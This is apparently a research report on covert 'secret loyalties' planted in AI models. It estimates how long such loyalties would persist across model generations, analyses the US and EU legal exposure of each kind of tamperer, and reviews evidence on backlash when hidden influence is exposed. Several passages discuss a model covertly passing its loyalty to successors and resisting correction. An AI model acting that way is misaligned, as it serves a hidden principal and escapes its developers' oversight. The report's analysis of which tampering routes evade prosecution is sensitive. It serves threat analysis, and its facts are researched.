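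The loyalty also has to stay the same from one generation to the next. Training sometimes teaches a model something broader than intended. A model meant to favour Kim Jong Un might learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, and its answers about other countries would expose the loyalty. Banerjee sees little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, since the hidden loyalties in research models, including Lamerton and Roger's, have behaved as intended. But people put those loyalties there, whereas a model passing its loyalty to its successor would have to act on its own initiative, in a company where staff and other AI systems might be checking its work. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models they knew could not yet do this.

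Banerjee mainly doubts whether a secret loyalty would last. If somebody adds one nine months into a year of training, the developer will spend the other three months teaching the model other things, and may erase the loyalty by accident. It could also be erased after release, because developers continue to train leading models. A lasting loyalty would therefore have to resist later changes, which is harder to achieve than the loyalty itself. That resistance would also give defenders something else to look for, since a model that resists ordinary correction is suspicious whoever it serves.

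Small differences in reliability would have a huge effect on how long such a loyalty lasted. If each handover succeeds with probability *s* and the developer replaces its model every *T* years, the loyalty lasts on average

$$\frac{T}{1-s}$$

years. With a new model every six months, a loyalty that survives 50% of handovers lasts one year on average. At 90% it lasts five years, and at 99% it lasts fifty. Faster replacement shortens these times too. With a new model every two months, the 90% loyalty would last only 20 months.

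The formula treats handovers as independent of each other, which they probably aren't. A loyalty that has got past a developer's checks once will probably do so again, so some loyalties would last much longer than the average. But a developer that improves its checks, or starts again with fresh data and different tools, could stop a loyalty from passing to any later model, even if the developer suspected nothing.

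Even if every successor model inherited the loyalty perfectly, it would stay inside one company's models and lose most of its value if customers moved to a competitor. But it might outlast the principal's position. Dismissing a chief executive normally ends that person's power over the company's products. If the models were secretly loyal to the former chief executive and built their own successors, the board could appoint a replacement and still be selling models that served the person it had fired. An executive who expects to lose the job next year would have an unusually strong reason to want such loyalty, since lobbying the board or the government might delay the dismissal but couldn't preserve this kind of control afterwards.

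## Legal exposure of each route

A chief executive who made a company's models secretly loyal before being fired may have committed no obvious crime, because the executive could change the models at will while in charge. An engineer who took a bribe to make the same change could go to prison. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with hackers, corrupt officials and dishonest advertisers in mind, so the punishment for tampering depends heavily on who did it and how they got access.

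### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes ordinary lobbying. It even gives some protection to deceptive campaigns. Around 1950, railroads in the eastern United States hired a public relations firm to campaign against truckers, and the firm passed off much of its material as the work of independent citizens. The truckers sued under antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads, because antitrust law doesn't forbid campaigning for government action, even if the aim is to hurt a competitor.

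A lobbyist who knowingly breaks the federal disclosure rules risks a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one who does so corruptly risks up to five years in prison. Wilfully failing to register as a foreign government's agent also carries up to five years, but in February 2025 the Justice Department said it would bring criminal charges for this only in cases resembling traditional espionage. Clock Tower X removed most of its legal risk by registering, though a contractor that hadn't registered might have faced only a demand to register.

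In the European Union, lobbyists generally have to join a public register before they can meet a commissioner. The main penalty for breaking the register's code of conduct is removal, so the lobbyist loses access but pays no fine.

### What counts as a bribe

American companies can give officials some benefits without committing bribery. While James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, the city bought $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from a local company, which gave him a cheque for $13,000 the next year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Snyder v. United States* (2024). Prosecutors won a conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it six to three (SCOTUSblog, *Snyder v. United States*). The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024) distinguishes bribes, which people typically pay or agree before an official act, from gratuities,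 which reward the act afterwards. The main federal statute covering state and local officials forbids only bribes. Other laws still forbid many gratuities, including those to federal officials.

*US Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Does Not Criminalize Gratuities* (Good, Junck et al., 2024) places the ruling in a line of decisions since at least 2010 that have narrowed corruption law. *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) concerned a Virginia governor who had accepted over $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman. The Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event isn't by itself an "official act", so selling such favours isn't necessarily bribery. For campaign donations, prosecutors generally have to prove an explicit promise of something in return.

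These rulings make tampering less attractive, because executives who can legally donate their own money to a senator's campaign and get a sympathetic hearing have less reason to risk prison by tampering with an AI model to slant a summary the senator reads.

### Sued for agreeing in public

Actors who seek influence openly can still be sued. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

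The plaintiffs' evidence is unusually public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' statements and press coverage, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for cooperation on a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) says the heads of the other companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

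The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That concession reflects the railroad ruling, which lets companies jointly ask the government to restrict competition but doesn't let them restrict it themselves while they wait for an answer.

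The subscribers are seeking three times their losses, as antitrust law allows. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a year's slowdown made the service 5% less valuable. Each would have lost $12, for a total of $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million.

Safety may not be much of a defence to an antitrust claim. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh the claimed safety benefit against the loss of competition. Most of the experts opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI companies but thought guidance from regulators would be useful.

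In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later dismissed their exemption request as "moat-digging".

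No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressed similar opinions. Such claims often fail early. In September a federal judge dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of conspiring for decades to delay renewable energy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*.

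Companies risk this kind of suit when they act together in public, but not when they lobby alone. The suit does show one legal advantage of secrecy, since a plaintiff's lawyer can write a complaint about a public statement within a week but can't write one about a slant until someone notices it.

### Intruders and foreign agents

Breaking into a developer's network to change a model is clearly a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal computer-crime law, makes it illegal to knowingly exploit a weakness to enter another organisation's systems without permission (Alston & Bird, 2026). Intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence. EU countries must also criminalise unauthorised interference with computer data.

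Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. The act is best known for punishing theft, but it also covers altering a trade secret without permission to benefit a foreign government, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A model's weights should normally qualify as a trade secret if the developer has kept them secret, but a prosecutor would need another law if they have been published.

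Foreign intelligence officers can avoid most of the legal risk by staying at home. In 2018, the United States charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the Democratic Party, and Russia has handed over none of them. The employees they recruit inside a company are much easier to arrest. Two Twitter employees used their access to look up information about critics of the Saudi government. One left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. In 2022, a jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. A government recruiting at an AI developer would therefore take on little of the legal risk itself, but might have to pay its recruits more for taking it.

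### Employees with valid access

Banerjee and Aarne note that nobody has tested whether the federal computer-crime law applies to employees who tamper with a model they are allowed to work on. Recent rulings make it harder to use against them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that the search wasn't a federal computer crime, despite its improper purpose, because the officer was entitled to use the database.

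A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to ordinary workplaces in August 2025. A debt collector had sued two former employees who broke its computer policies. The court held that such violations aren't federal crimes under the law, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Ruling Forces a Shift in Employer CFAA Probes* explains that employers in that court's region can't use the law against employees who misuse information they are allowed to access, unless the employees get past a technical barrier such as a firewall. So an engineer who slants a model through an ordinary training job may be safe from this part of the law, but may not be if they steal a colleague's login to do it.

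A separate part of the law forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and an employee's right to use a system doesn't include a right to damage it. In 2017, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT worker who had full access to his employer's network and deleted its backups. Prosecutors also used this provision against Zeng, a former game-company employee. According to Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?*, they dropped the trade-secret charges but kept a felony charge for "damaging" a company laptop.

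The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A hidden backdoor fits that definition fairly well, since the program no longer does what it is supposed to. A change that makes the model describe a mining company slightly more favorably fits less well, because the developer may never have decided how the model should describe the company, and the engineer's lawyer could point that out.

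Bribery makes the case much easier to prosecute. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited "honest services" fraud, a scheme to deprive someone of another person's loyal service, to bribes and kickbacks. Private employees can still commit it by accepting a bribe to betray their employer, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. California separately criminalizes commercial bribery. These laws apply to both the engineer and the oil company's representative who pays the engineer.

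An engineer who slants a model out of political conviction, without being paid to do it, is harder to convict, because *Skilling* removed unpaid disloyalty from honest-services fraud. This gives a principal a good reason to look for engineers who already believe in its cause. The employer can still fire such an engineer and probably sue for breach of contract.

Developers can sue the buyer too. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* describes a case in which several pest-control companies accused a competitor of bribing their sales representatives for password-protected data. The appeals court broadly interpreted the losses companies can sue for under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A developer in the Tenth Circuit might therefore be able to claim more than the cost of repairing its model.

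Outsiders who only publish text face much less legal risk. A billionaire can fill a hundred websites with praise for low taxes in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, and the First Amendment protects the websites even if the plan works. Planting text designed to create a backdoor might count as intentional damage, but that is also untested.

### A developer that changes its own model

These computer-crime laws don't easily apply to a company that changes its own product. If a developer's owner orders staff to make its chatbot play down a fraud suit, the company has authorised the change. A customer, investor or government agency has to show instead that the company deceived them.

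For consumers, the obvious claim is deceptive advertising. The FTC can act if a company's statement or omission would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. But it usually can't fine a first offender for ordinary deception. It orders the company to stop, and breaking that order can lead to fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Subscribers can sue under state laws, but someone who asked one question about the owner's lawsuit would struggle to show much of a loss, and most users of the free version have paid nothing.

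Investors, who have more money at stake, can sue for fraud if a company tells them that nobody interferes with its chatbot's answers and its shares fall when the truth comes out. Executives who lied can be prosecuted. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone isn't enough for a claim under the main anti-fraud rule. A company that has said nothing about neutrality is therefore safer than one that has claimed its chatbot is neutral.

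A false assurance to a government customer can be more expensive. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each false claim for payment. If an agency pays $10 million for a chatbot it would have valued at $8 million had it known about the slant, its loss is $2 million, and the developer could owe $6 million plus penalties. The agency would have to show that the false assurance mattered to its decision to pay, which is easier now that the 2025 executive order makes neutrality a condition of federal purchases. If the agency learned about the slant and kept paying, the developer could argue that neutrality did not matter to the agency.

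Campaign law bars American companies from giving anything of value to a candidate for federal office, and help that they coordinate with the candidate counts as a gift. If a campaign manager asks a developer to make its chatbot harsher about an opponent and the developer agrees, both are probably breaking the law. Knowing and wilful violations involving at least $25,000 in a year can bring up to five years in prison, although prosecutors and defendants could dispute what a slanted answer is worth.

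A developer that acts alone has less legal exposure. Since *Citizens United*, it can spend as much as it likes on independent campaigning in the US. It has to report messages that expressly call on people to vote for or against someone, but a chatbot can make a candidate sound slightly less honest without doing that. EU rules are broader. Since October 2025, a message counts as political advertising if somebody produces it, normally for pay or as part of a campaign, to influence a vote or a law. It must carry a label naming the sponsor, and fines for violations can reach 6% of annual turnover. An oil company that secretly paid a developer to slant answers about a European climate law could fall under those rules.

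### The free-speech defence

An American developer accused of slanting its chatbot would probably argue that it has a right to. Its best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state can't interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A developer could argue that deciding what a chatbot says about abortion, or about the developer's own lawsuits, is the same kind of editorial choice.

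Nobody knows whether this would succeed. The *Moody* majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a company is expressing anything if it leaves the decisions to an AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to rule at an early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech.

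Given these doubts, the defence is strongest if someone at the company deliberately chose the slant, because then it expresses somebody's view. But the most convenient excuse for a developer that has been caught is that the slant was an accident of training, and it can't easily argue both. Defending its right to slant its chatbot in court will also require the company to admit that it did, which may upset customers more than the original accusation.

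The defence is also much weaker if the developer has promised neutrality. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or excuse the press from keeping its promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers named a source to whom their reporters had promised anonymity. The Supreme Court held that the source could sue over the broken promise under ordinary state law, even though the published story was true. By contrast, when a consumer group accused Fox News of deceiving viewers about Covid-19, courts in Washington state dismissed the case on free-speech grounds.

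Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as calling a chatbot the most honest in the world, as sales talk. OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products is more specific, so a deliberate violation could support a deception claim. Developers that don't want to limit what they can do later therefore have a reason to promise as little as possible.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

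The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A regulator that wanted to use the ban against a slanted chatbot would have to prove that:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
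4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

For the second step, the regulator can rely on effect instead of intent, which helps a great deal when the developer blames an accident. But the other steps would be difficult to prove if the slant were small. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the covert chatbot moved opinion by about 1 point, and the true effect could have been zero. A regulator with similar evidence would struggle to show that anyone had made a different decision. It is also unclear whether voting for a different candidate counts as a significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines count financial harm, so the ban would apply more easily to a chatbot that secretly steered pensioners into a bad investment.

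Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €1.4 billion.

The act also classes AI systems "intended to be used" for influencing elections as high-risk, which brings extra duties. But it defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer that secretly slants a chatbot before an election would presumably not mention this purpose in those documents, so the chatbot might not be classed as high-risk.

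The rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, may be more useful for catching tampering. They require developers to document how they trained and tested these models and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that several leading developers have signed lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

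Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same €20 billion company, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that denied a slant could be fined for lying even if the slant was too weak to break the ban. The fines apply to companies, and the act does not provide for prison sentences. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

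### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic risks. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also explain how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes by outsiders or their own staff. A developer that violates its published framework can be penalised up to $1 million. A company that failed to stop an engineer from tampering with a model might therefore be liable for poor security, but a change ordered by the chief executive would probably count as authorised.

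The law requires developers to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. They wouldn't have to report a change that made a chatbot favour one bidder for a road contract. The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. An engineer who reported a political slant would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who disclose suspected illegal acts, so they would need some idea of which law the slant broke.

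New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it focuses on severe harm, but it has no comparable whistleblower section.

California has an older law against using bots to mislead voters, but it forbids only hiding that the bot is artificial, which a chatbot called ChatGPT doesn't do. In Europe, people who report violations of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026, so a developer's European staff should find it easier to speak up.

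### When a government asks for the slant

American officials may not coerce a company into suppressing speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator, Maria Vullo, for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with it. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

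Users of a slanted chatbot would find it hard to show that they have standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they couldn't show that the officials had caused them specific harm. Those plaintiffs at least knew which posts had been removed, while someone who reads a slanted summary of a tax bill doesn't know that anything is missing. The developer is in the best position to sue, but it won't want to if it agreed to the slant in return for a contract.

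Congress also forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda. In 2005, government auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its school reforms without telling audiences he was being paid. Williams later repaid $34,000 in a settlement. A similar deal with an AI developer would be illegal for the same reason, though the Williams case suggests that the penalty would be small.

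A separate rule forbids intelligence agencies from taking covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but it doesn't forbid them from secretly influencing foreigners if the president approves. An agency could claim it wanted to slant a chatbot's answers only in Arabic. But Americans who speak Arabic would see the same answers, and a Crypto AG-style backdoor in a popular coding model would be even harder to confine to foreign users.

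Federal prosecutors answer to the president, so they would be unlikely to pursue tampering that the president wanted. Whistleblowers can bring a False Claims Act case themselves, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that the government can usually have such a case dismissed over their objection. A former president would also have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

### Who could go to prison

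The clearest criminal cases involve people with relatively little power, while the executives and officials with the easiest access can more plausibly claim they were allowed to change the model.

| Who is behind the change | Main legal risk | How serious the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence officer | Computer crime, economic espionage | Clear crime, but a trial is unlikely |
| Employee recruited by a foreign state | The same, plus acting as a foreign agent | Clear crime |
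| Bribed employee and the company that pays | Honest-services fraud, commercial bribery | Clear crime for both |
| Unpaid employee with valid access | Computer damage, breach of contract | Dismissal and a civil suit; prosecution uncertain |
| Developer that promised neutrality | Deception, false claims, EU fines | Civil claims; prosecution if executives lied deliberately |
| Developer that promised nothing | The EU's ban, if the harm is serious | Little in the United States |
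| Official who presses a developer | Constitutional claims, spending rules | Little |
| Outsider who publishes text | Foreign-agent registration, if working for a foreign state | Little |

Secrecy can also delay discovery until it is too late to prosecute. Federal prosecutors normally have five years from a crime to bring charges. At the 10% yearly exposure rate used earlier, an engineer who took a single bribe to slant a model would have about a 59% chance of passing that deadline undiscovered. The oil company that paid the bribe is less safe, because an engineer caught before then can offer to testify against it in return for a shorter sentence.

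## Backlash against hidden and open influence

An actor whose secret influence is exposed can lose customers, staff and political allies even if no court punishes it. Open influence also provokes opposition, but it does so from the start, because opponents can see what the actor is doing. The most precise evidence on the cost of exposure comes from the stock market.

### What leaked donations did to share prices

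In September 2014, someone accidentally posted online a schedule of meetings between the Republican Governors Association and its donors. *The New York Times* then named 91 companies that had given to a linked nonprofit, which didn't have to disclose its donors. Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, examined what happened to the 66 that were publicly traded.

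Werner used an event study, which compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement one would have expected without it. In its simplest form, the difference, called the abnormal return, is

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here *R* is the share's actual return, *R_m* is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 0.5% on the day of the leak, the share should rise 0.6%. If the share rises 1% instead, the abnormal return is 0.4%, or $80 million for a company worth $20 billion. A single company's shares could have risen for many reasons, so the study averages over all the donors.

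On average, the donors' shares did better than expected. The gains were larger for companies in heavily regulated industries and for those that had already given openly to candidates. Companies that had recently faced a shareholder resolution to disclose their political spending lost value.

The average gain is surprising, because the leak ended secrecy that should have been valuable to these companies. Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions* reports Werner's explanation that investors took a donation as a sign of access to governors and their senior staff. The share price therefore reflects news of both the access and the exposure. If learning about the access added 0.6% to a company's value and getting caught took away 0.2%, the shares would rise by 0.4% and the penalty would not be visible. Exposing a slanted model would bring investors no such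 good news, since the developer would presumably have to remove the slant.

A different leak, in 2011, had the opposite effect. A whistleblower revealed the corporate sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative bills for state legislators. *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) applied the same method and found that the sponsors' shares did worse than expected on average. Texas McCombs reports that more than 59% of the 169 companies had negative returns, with average losses between 0.06% and 2.66% depending on the number of days counted.

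The Council was already controversial for supporting "stand your ground" gun laws, while the governors' group was not. Investors also reacted more negatively when a company's employees leaned liberal, as they did at Amazon and General Mills, and less negatively when the company had a strong record of social responsibility. What a company had secretly supported seems to have mattered more than its secrecy.

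*Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) added a third leak and tracked companies' market value relative to their assets for two years after each leak. This ratio rose by 7.7% for the governors' donors and by 2.8% for the Council's sponsors, although the second figure is statistically weak. It fell by 14.1% for companies tied to Americans for Job Security, which had spent $15 million on advertisements attacking Barack Obama.

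That fall was measured in only 16 companies, seven of them linked to the group through a board member's personal donation. The list came out in October 2019, so the following two years include the worst of the pandemic, which hurt some industries far more than others. But another result suggests that investors feared retaliation. When Joe Biden, Obama's former vice president, won the 2020 election, shares in companies that mostly gave to Democrats rose, except those exposed as donors to the group that had attacked Obama.

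Guedhami and colleagues found that after the companies' donations were exposed, the governors' donors disclosed more of their political spending, while the donors behind the attack advertisements disclosed less.

### Customers and staff

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a fund manager who thinks secret donations harm democracy may still buy the shares. Voters who resent the donations but own no shares can't respond by selling. Summarising Werner's study, Leiponen warns that groups other than investors may react badly.

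Customers' power to punish a company also varies. Werner found the largest gains in heavily regulated industries such as electricity, where customers often can't switch companies. But someone who stops trusting a chatbot can switch to another in a minute. Staff also have more power at an AI developer than at most companies, because competitors would gladly hire its best engineers.

Investors can penalize a company heavily even when the law does not. *The Value of Names* studied mining companies that news reports had linked to the killing of local activists. Courts rarely punish anyone in such cases, but the median company lost over $100 million in market value within ten days. A slightly slanted answer from an AI model about a tax bill would shock people much less, so the study shows only that backlash can be expensive without a conviction.

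Little direct evidence shows whether users leave a chatbot after a bias scandal. People who used Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot were slightly less inclined to keep it, and the Pentagon chose xAI as a supplier soon after the Grok episodes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people warned about partisan bias said they were less willing to use AI, but saying this in a survey is easier than moving years of conversations to a competitor.

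### Volkswagen's hidden software

Volkswagen is the best-documented case of a company hiding software that served its own interests. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

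Volkswagen concealed its emissions cheating for about seven years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had made for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed fix. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

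Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. The scandal eventually cost the company over €30 billion in fines, compensation, repairs and buybacks. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week of the announcement but denied wrongdoing. A German court suspended his trial because of his poor health. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and gave two of them prison sentences.

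Customers were more forgiving. Volkswagen Group's worldwide sales fell by about 2% in 2015, then reached a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, when the group overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. The Volkswagen brand's American sales fell in both years, partly because it had stopped selling diesels there, but recovered in 2017. So most of the lasting cost came from regulators and courts, which had a clear violation to punish.

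An AI developer caught slanting its chatbot might face milder consequences than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen broke a numerical limit that anyone with the right equipment could check, but no law limits how favourably a chatbot may describe a mining company. The developer could also replace its model overnight, while Volkswagen had to repair or buy back vehicles. Finally, the developer could plausibly blame the slant on its training data. Volkswagen had no similar excuse, because software that switches on pollution controls during a test has no innocent purpose.

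In other ways the developer is more vulnerable. A Volkswagen owner who felt cheated still had a car that drove well. If people use a chatbot because they trust its answers, a scandal about those answers damages the product itself. Distrust can also spread to competitors. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the emissions scandal reduced American sales of other German carmakers, although they had no part in Volkswagen's scheme. A tampering scandal at one developer could make people doubt every chatbot, giving them less reason to switch.

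### How voters react to foreign meddling

If the principal is a foreign government, voters' anger may matter more than lost sales. *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) describes an experiment with 2,948 American adults. Each read about an imaginary presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out or helped the winner in a particular way.

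| What the foreign country did | Share who disapproved of its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stayed out | 5% |
| Endorsed a candidate | 40% |
| Endorsed a candidate and made threats | 57% |
| Spread damaging but true information | 80% |
| Spread lies | 86% |
| Hacked voting machines | 90% |
| Gave money | 91% |

People object more to the methods that states usually hide. But the experiment didn't compare the same act done openly and in secret, so it can't show how much of the anger was about secrecy. An openly announced gift of money might have been just as unpopular as a secret one.

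The reaction also depended on who benefited. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when a foreign country endorsed a Republican, but by only 26 when it endorsed a Democrat. Democrats' trust in the election fell sharply when threats or endorsements helped the Republican and barely changed when they helped the Democrat. Republicans showed much the same bias toward their own party.

This division may help a hostile government. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, found that Americans reject a military response to election meddling even when their own party is the target. They conclude that meddling can weaken a rival without provoking the demand for retaliation that an ordinary attack would. A foreign intelligence service that slanted a popular chatbot might therefore benefit even if it were caught, because Americans would argue about whom the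 chatbot had helped and trust the election result less.

Levin's research also suggests that governments seldom suffer much for meddling. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), Levin found that after a failed intervention, the target country usually rebuilds relations with the intervener and doesn't retaliate. O'Rourke found more lasting hostility after failed American attempts to overthrow governments, but those were much more serious attacks.

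Domestic politicians who seek foreign help don't lose many supporters either. Tomz and Weeks describe experiments from 2023 in the University at Buffalo's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*. Even after learning for certain that their party's candidate had asked a foreign country for help, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans still preferred that candidate. The few who defected could decide a close election.

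Candidates lost less support when people disputed what had happened, or when party leaders defended them. Tampering with a model would be particularly easy to dispute, and the favoured party's supporters might think the chatbot was right.

### Opponents who lobby back

An actor that seeks influence openly can meet resistance immediately, without first being exposed. In *Counteractive Lobbying*, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) argued that groups often lobby to cancel out their opponents' lobbying. This helps explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. If a bank's lobbyist visits a senator who supports consumer protection, a consumer group has a reason to visit too, because the senator might otherwise change sides.

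The evidence that groups lobby to counter their opponents is mixed. Austen-Smith and Wright found counteractive lobbying in the Senate, though Baumgartner and Leech disputed their findings in 1996. *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* cites surveys in which groups were more likely to lobby where their opponents were active, and a study in which companies responded to unions. Solowiej and Collins (2009), in *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court*, found strong support for the theory in the briefs that outside groups filed between 1953 and 2001. But opposing groups may both file briefs because a case matters to both, even if neither is responding to the other.

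How much an actor gains from a new effort depends on whether its opponents can respond. *Competitive lobbying in the influence production process* (Egerod and Junk, 2022) adapts a model by the economist Gary Becker in which two camps put pressure on government from opposite sides. If one camp becomes stronger and the other can react, both increase their pressure and the balance hardly changes. If the other camp can't react, the first gains a lasting advantage. The paper's data on 50 issues in five European countries fit the model's prediction that whatever makes one camp more successful makes the other less so.

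Suppose a company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort on both sides. If it and its opponents each spend $2 million on lobbying, each has a 50% chance. If the company openly adds $2 million and its opponents match it, its chance is still 50%. If it instead secretly slants an AI model, with an effect worth another $2 million of lobbying, its opponents don't know to respond, and its chance rises to 67% (4 out of 6).

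However, people can still oppose the effects of secret tampering when they don't know the cause. A union that sees a ministry's draft become less friendly to workers will send its lobbyists whether or not it knows that a slanted AI summary changed the minister's mind. To avoid opposition altogether, the manipulator needs an effect that is also hard to notice, such as a supplier narrowly missing a shortlist.

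### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies recently saw how quickly open political spending attracts opponents. In August 2025, investors and the president of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Within months, a rival network called Public First appeared. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First aimed to counter Leading the Future and that its donors included Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

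By June the rivals had outspent the network they were formed to oppose. Fortune (2026) cites a tally of nearly $28 million from groups that wanted stronger safeguards and $22 million from those that wanted lighter rules. Much of the money went to a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's RAISE Act. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

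Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's spending also made many more voters aware of the dispute. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

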